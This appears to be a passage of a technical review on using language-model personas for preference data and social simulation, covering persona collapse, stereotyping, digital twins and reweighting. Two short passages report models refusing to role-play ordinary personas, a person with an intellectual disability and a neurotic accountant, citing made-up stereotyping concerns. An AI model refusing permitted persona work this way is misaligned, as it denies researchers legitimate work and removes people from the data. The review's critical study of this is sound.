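Developers may not need demographic labels to generate varied responses for preference data. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared these labels with other ways of varying a prompt, including personality types, star signs and short biographies with details such as a cat named George. Every model could produce its widest range of responses without sensitive demographic labels, and the biographies usually did best. One measure unfairly favored the biographies, because responses often repeated details from them. Star signs also worked, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt adds some variety, though that variety may not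 be substantive.

Telling a model to avoid stereotypes is less reliable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this using profiles of 100 people from a long-running British survey, comparing the model's variety within groups with that of the real respondents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between model and human variety was 0.38 with a demographic profile and 0.41 with an added instruction against stereotypes. Giving the model each person's recorded life events lowered the gap to 0.32. Random events lowered it to 0.34, so having more detail of any kind accounted for much of the benefit. Their method, which also trains a small set of weights for each person, reached 0.29.

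Safety training can cause a different problem by making models refuse to write as some personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of persona collapse (the clustering of many personas' responses into a few patterns), found that one model sometimes refused to write as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Such a refusal avoids the stereotype but removes the person from the data.

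### How much generalisation is acceptable

Some generalisation about groups is unavoidable. No description can list every opinion, and a model that inferred nothing from age or religion would have no basis for writing differently for a devout widow and a secular engineer. Li and colleagues consider the argument that this makes flattening a necessary simplification. They object to how models abstract, rather than to abstraction itself, because models don't represent how beliefs and values vary with combinations of age, race, class and experience.

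Assuming that a persona holds its group's majority view is easier to justify when predicting one person's choice than when generating a set of responses. Suppose 80% of a group holds a view. A simulated judge that assumes every member holds it will be right 80% of the time, while one that assigns it at random to 80% of the personas will be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But if a model assumes every member holds the view when writing candidate responses for 100 members of the group, the minority view never appears. And if the prompt already states a persona's opinion, the model has nothing to guess, so predictive accuracy doesn't justify replacing that opinion with the majority view.

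Generalisations also need to be accurate. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that steering three models on one personality trait also changed others. This might be expected, since traits are related in people too, but the pattern of changes matched the human pattern only weakly. The correlation between the two patterns was about 0.4 when steering towards the low end of a trait and between −0.11 and 0.20 when steering towards the high end.

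Making models more responsive to identity may not help by itself. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models that adapted more to a speaker's gender when asked also tended to show more gender stereotypes when gender was irrelevant. It is safer to put the relevant opinion in the prompt and include demographic details only when the question requires them.

Stereotypes can also enter through the labels. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models appear to stereotype some demographic groups. For example, a model might write a pacifist response for a liberal who wants a larger military, and a simulated judge with the same bias might mark it as her favourite. Because the response and the label agree, the mistake can be found only by checking them against her stated opinion.

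## Whether a set of personas resembles a population

Suppose two groups make up 70% and 30% of a population, and 20% of the first group and 60% of the second support a policy, so total support is 32%. A developer creates personas in the same 70–30 proportion and asks a model for each one's opinion. If 5% of the personas in the first group and 95% of those in the second support the policy, the total is again 32%. The personas match the population's demographics and overall opinion, but most of the disagreement within each group has disappeared.

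The opposite mistake can produce the same total. If the model's answers don't depend on a persona's group, 32% of each group might support the policy.

| Population | Support in first group | Support in second group | Total support | Chance that two people in the same group disagree | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 60% | 32% | 37% | 15% |
| Simulated, groups exaggerated | 5% | 95% | 32% | 10% | 78% |
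| Simulated, groups ignored | 32% | 32% | 32% | 44% | 0% |

If the personas in the second row acted as simulated judges, they would favour a supportive response for nearly everyone in the second group, although 40% of its real members oppose the policy.

A set of personas can match the population's totals on each question and still get the correlations between answers wrong. If half the population supports each of two policies, the share that supports both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduces the real correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. In another study it cites, simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too closely correlated. A developer therefore has to compare combinations of answers as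 well as the total for each question.

### Three measures of persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* compares models' answers to a 44-question personality test with those of 2,058 Americans. Eight models each took the test as 1,144 different personas. Each persona had 26 attributes, including age, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. A set of 44 answers can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space, so each population forms a cloud of points that can be described with three measures.

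Coverage is the share of people who have a persona nearby. The researchers count a persona as nearby if it is no farther from the person than that person's *k*-th nearest human neighbour. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 5 on a single question, and *k* is 1. Their nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 3 points away. A persona at 1.5 is near enough to the first two people but not the third, so coverage is two-thirds, and it would still be two-thirds with a hundred personas at 1.5.

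Uniformity shows whether the personas bunch together. The researchers measure the distance from random points in the space to the nearest persona, and from a sample of personas to their own nearest neighbours. With $D_{\text{random}}$ and $D_{\text{persona}}$ as the two totals, uniformity is

$$H = \frac{D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{persona}}}$$

Randomly scattered personas score about 0.5. If they form tight clusters, most random points are far from any persona while the personas are close to one another, so the score approaches 1.

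Complexity estimates how many independent ways the personas differ from those around them. If $r_\ell$ is the distance from a persona to its $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

In a space with many dimensions, most of a sphere's volume is near its surface, so a point's neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. The estimate is 1.4 dimensions if the closer neighbours are typically half as far away as the *k*-th, and about 14 if they are typically 93% as far away.

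| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. Most produced clusters that varied in about five to seven dimensions, possibly because each description set a level for five traits, and a model that relied mainly on those levels would vary in about five ways. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained to play literary characters, chose the middle option in 84% of its answers.

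MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, shows why one measure is not enough. Its answers were complex and evenly spread, but almost none resembled those of real people. Much of its variety was also random. When each persona wrote three self-introductions, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and length.

Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised the models' coverage and complexity only slightly and made their clustering worse. A collection with a billion personas, such as PersonaHub, may therefore produce no more variety than a much smaller one if the same model answers for all of them.

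The study is limited because most of its models are small and none is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The personas also come from several countries, while the human answers are all American. The researchers expect a worldwide sample to be harder to cover.

### Following a persona too closely

The models that follow their personas most closely may not produce the most realistic populations. The researchers compared personas with high and low levels of each trait using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. Every model that followed the assigned levels closely (a rank correlation above 0.9) had a *d* above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7.

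*The Chameleon's Limit* notes that personality researchers usually find values of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people and call 2 "huge". Those figures set a strict standard here, because the trait itself defines the two groups. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the value between the top and bottom thirds is about 4. The models still exaggerate the difference, but by less than the usual figures suggest.

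Training models to play personas narrowed the populations they produced in both cases studied. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for the version trained on literary characters. For Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training, then to 0.38 in a related model that had also had reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised complexity from 4.6 to 6.8, but the added variety made the personas less like real people.

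### Why politics explained so little

The same models also answered as personas on 131 moral dilemmas, rating who was in the wrong in a conflict someone described. Political identity explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. This resembles the third row of the first table, where the model ignores the groups. But the studies of caricature and flattening found that models often rely too much on group labels.

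The two findings are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. A person's politics may have little bearing on a dispute between friends, and the study has no human answers to show how much of the variation politics should explain. The model was also instructed to act as an impartial observer, which may have weakened the persona's influence. Some models' answers varied little anyway. For example, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the dilemmas.

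A model can also ignore an attribute in one task and stereotype it in another. In the self-introductions, the models stated a persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. One model refused to play an accountant who was highly neurotic and disagreeable, partly because such a person might not suit a stable accounting career. The persona's lack of education is a more reasonable objection, but the one about temperament is a stereotype about accountants, which a measure of variation in moral answers would not detect.

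### Simulating particular people

Models may produce too little variety because the persona descriptions they receive are too thin. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) using digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article.

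The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The extra information also made little difference to accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
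| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation improved more than the accuracy because the twins became better at ranking people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while the twins might predict 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the twins' predictions rank the two people correctly.

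On average, the twins' answers differed from the real people's by 25% of the scale. They differed by 18% from the answers of a model given no personal information, and by 13% from those of a model given only demographics. So giving the model hundreds of a person's answers moved it only a short way from a guess based on demographics. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

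Too little variation is partly a result of making each prediction as accurate as possible. When a forecast has a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome, the linear forecast with the smallest squared error has a standard deviation one-fifth that of the outcome. Guesses close to the average can therefore be sensible for each person but, taken together, vary too little to resemble a real population.

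The kind of information may matter too. A version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) revised after the twin study applied the same checks to simulations based on people's detailed accounts of themselves. These simulations agreed with their participants 70% to 73% of the time, more often than they agreed with the base model. Simulations built from personas still relied heavily on demographics.

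### Asking for the whole distribution

Another approach is to ask a model to estimate the distribution of a population's answers, instead of one person's answer at a time. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared the two approaches using profiles of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In one version, 40 characters chose separately among several reactions to a scenario. In the other, the model used Verbalized Sampling to estimate the share of people who would choose each reaction.

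When the characters chose separately, the most popular option received 69% of the choices on average, compared with 36% in the model's direct estimates. The difference was greatest when one option seemed the most rational, but it also appeared in questions of taste. In one scenario about food, 96% of characters chose the same option. The choices and the estimates both come from a model, however, so this comparison alone cannot show which is closer to Turkish opinion.

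Özkan also compared simulated answers with the real survey. With ordinary persona prompting, the answers had 40% to 56% of the human spread (standard deviation). Verbalized Sampling raised this to 126% to 137%, which is too varied, but its answers matched the survey better overall, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the temperature had almost no effect, because it doesn't make the personas differ more from one another.

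In a test on a past election, 88% of the separately simulated voters chose the largest party, which had won 42.6% of the vote. The model's direct estimate of the party's share was almost exactly right, probably because its training data included the result. Estimates for subgroups were less reliable. In one test, an irrelevant change to the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 1.13 points for a relevant change.

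Özkan recommends estimating the overall distribution first and then giving each character an answer that suits both the distribution and the character's profile. This avoids having everyone choose the same option and needs only one request per scenario. But a correct overall distribution doesn't determine who should hold which opinion. If the assignment follows stereotypes, the two groups in the opening example could still end up with 5% and 95% support.

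Fine-tuning on surveys is an unreliable alternative. Skobelev and colleagues found that it brought the variety of survey answers close to the human level. But in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a cross-cultural study, it made answers less varied, and the best model kept only half of the human spread. The studies used different measures, but because their results conflict, a developer should check the spread after fine-tuning.

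### Matching known statistics

Building personas from official statistics, as PERSONA did with census records, can make them more representative. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) does this on a much larger scale. The first release drew on US Census data and research on names and personality traits. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* has since grown to six million personas with more than 560 occupations. Meyer and Corneil report in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that the full collection covers seven countries with about 53 million personas, and that NVIDIA also uses it to train its own models.

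In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested whether the Korean personas answer like Koreans. The dataset's creators sample details such as age, education and occupation from official statistics, then have a language model write each persona's background and hobbies. Kim and Cho had two models answer survey questions as about 8,000 of these personas. They weighted the personas to match a national survey of 8,693 people on age and sex, then compared the results with that survey.

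The questions covered eight digital services, such as messaging apps and generative AI. The simulated rates of use were off by an average of 14 to 19 percentage points. In the survey, 62% of people had used short-form video, compared with 25% of the personas played by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 48% of those played by EXAONE, a Korean model. Gemini tended to underestimate how much older people use these services, while EXAONE's errors fit a general tendency to answer yes. The two models gave different estimates of use in Korea from the same personas, and both were wrong even though the personas' age and sex proportions were right.

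The alternative is to match how the personas answer. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, started with more than 160,000 personas that a model had written from people's blog, Reddit and Twitter posts. A model then took a Big Five personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million people. They selected personas in two stages:

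1. For each persona, they estimated how common its pattern of answers was among people and among personas, and divided the first figure by the second. If a pattern makes up 10% of human answers and 5% of the personas' answers, the ratio is 2. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios.
2. They used optimal transport, a method that finds a low-cost way to match two sets of points, to pair the remaining personas with human answers. The cost of a pair grows with the squared difference between its answers. Personas with lower costs had a higher chance of selection.

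On the personality test, the final set had 38% to 50% less error than the best existing set for each of three models. Part of this improvement came from better starting material, which had an average error of 0.264 across the models before selection, compared with 0.383 for the best existing set. Selection then lowered the error by 29%, to 0.186.

Selecting personas to match human personality scores helped much less on tests not used for selection. On three other psychological questionnaires, it lowered the average error from 0.239 to 0.226, or about 5%. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their personas fall short of the human distribution even on the test used for selection.

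### Seeking coverage first

In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind project, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite aim. They try to cover every plausible combination of relevant views, including rare ones, and leave the proportions for later. Their generator is a program that takes a short description of a situation and the dimensions on which people should differ, such as diet and budget for customers of a food delivery app.

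The generator first has a language model list the personas one after another and decide where each falls on every dimension. The model can therefore put a vegan with little money next to a big spender who loves steak. The generator then uses separate requests to expand each entry into a full description.

To improve the program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits code and keeps the versions that score best. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires on subjects ranging from organic farming in Kenya to job losses caused by AI, and the researchers set aside ten for the final test. For each training questionnaire, a candidate program created 25 personas. Another model answered the questions as each persona, considering the situation, what kind of person the persona was, and what such a person would do. Six scores rewarded sets of personas that spread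 widely and left few gaps. The search ran for 500 rounds.

The table compares the best program with four alternatives. The first column shows coverage of all possible positions on the ten test questionnaires. The other two compare 100 personas' answers to a Big Five test with those of 1,000 people. In the last column, 0 would mean the two distributions are identical.

| Source of personas | Coverage of possible positions | Coverage of human answers | Distance from human distribution |
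|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.82 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator revised by Claude Opus 4.6 for diversity | 0.65 | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.73 | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Generator based on childhood memories | 0.49 | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 0.44 | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved generator came closest to the human distribution, although matching it was not the goal. Most of the alternatives clustered around agreeable answers, so spreading the personas out also made them more realistic. About 98% of the personas fell within the range of human answers, so the variety did not come from impossible people.

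The comparison with Nemotron-Personas somewhat favours the generator, because the generator takes as input the dimensions on which its personas will be tested, while the Nemotron personas were a random sample from a general collection. The human answers came from an online personality test, whose users may not represent any national population. Even the best generator missed more than a third of the human range.

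Paglieri and colleagues also looked at free-form responses, which are closer to preference data. In one scenario, a distracted driver had badly damaged the persona's car. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, while those from the evolved generator ranged from calm to openly angry. This comparison relied partly on reading examples, and the researchers note that embedding scores for such text are noisy.

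### What reweighting can repair

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a set with full coverage can always be resampled later to match a real population. Resampling, or reweighting, counts some personas more than others. If $p$ is the real share of a type of person and $q$ is its share among the personas, each persona of that type receives the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{q}$$

In the opening example, each person belongs to one of two groups and either supports or opposes the policy, so there are four types of people. The table shows the weights for the exaggerated simulation and for a set with equal numbers of each type.

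| Type of person | Real share | Exaggerated set | Weight | Equal set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, supports | 14% | 3.5% | 4.0 | 25% | 0.56 |
| First group, opposes | 56% | 66.5% | 0.84 | 25% | 2.24 |
| Second group, supports | 18% | 28.5% | 0.63 | 25% | 0.72 |
| Second group, opposes | 12% | 1.5% | 8.0 | 25% | 0.48 |

Both weighted sets now have the right level of support in each group. But only 15 of the 1,000 exaggerated personas belong to the second group and oppose the policy, and they are weighted to represent 120 people. If all 15 give the same reason, weighting makes that reason count eight times as much but adds no other reasons. The uneven weights also make estimates less precise. For estimating an average, the 1,000 exaggerated personas give about as much precision as 475 equally weighted ones, and the equal set gives about as much as 658. The main advantage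 of seeking coverage first is that it helps avoid missing a type entirely, which weighting cannot fix.

Weighting by group alone would have changed nothing, because the groups already had the right sizes. To calculate the weights in the table, the developer must know how opinion divides within each group, which may be what they wanted to find out. Reweighting is therefore most useful when real data on one question can improve the answers to others, which works only if the questions are related in the same way among personas as among people. For instance, when Hu and colleagues selected personas by personality, the benefit carried over only slightly to other questionnaires.

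Reweighting also can't correct what an individual persona says. A model may write a persona that opposes the policy for reasons no real opponent would give, and increasing that persona's weight only makes those reasons more common.

### Choosing an aim for each use

When real people will choose among candidate responses, those responses first need to cover a wide range of viewpoints. For the grief prompt, a developer could use a persona generator that varies religious belief and the wish for practical help, then take one response from a persona at each combination of high and low. Paglieri and colleagues did not build preference data this way, so its benefit for training is untested.

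If personas also act as judges and the set gives every view equal space, pooling their choices without weights would overstate rare preferences. The developer needs to weight the personas using real people's preferences, or train on each persona's choices separately so that the frequency of each persona matters less.

Stress tests also need coverage. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000. A representative sample of 100 personas has about a 10% chance of including such a user (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while a set designed to cover unusual users may reveal the problem quickly. The developer must then use the real proportion of such users in the population to estimate how many people would be affected.

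Representativeness matters most for estimating public opinion, which is also where simulated personas are least reliable. In the digital-twin study, average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. The choice of model can also matter more than the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) used nine open models to estimate people's preferences among airports, restaurants and products. For airports, estimates differed more between Llama models of different sizes than within any one model when the researchers changed details such as the traveller's profile.

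Checking only the average would miss many of these errors. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the answers varied. They recommend reporting both. A developer should also report the variation within and between groups, because the exaggerated simulation in the opening example has the right average and total variation.

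Real answers can correct some of the error, but they may be more useful on their own. Kim and Cho used about 2,600 survey responses to adjust their personas, which reduced the average error for each age and sex group from 18.3 to 4.9 percentage points with Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 with EXAONE. Using the same responses without personas gave an error of 3.6 points. The adjusted personas were more accurate only when fewer than about 250 to 860 real responses were available, depending on the model, and they never beat the best method that used real responses alone by more than 2.3 points. A set of 8,000 Gemini personas cost only about $25, but a developer who can survey several hundred people will usually get a better estimate from their answers.
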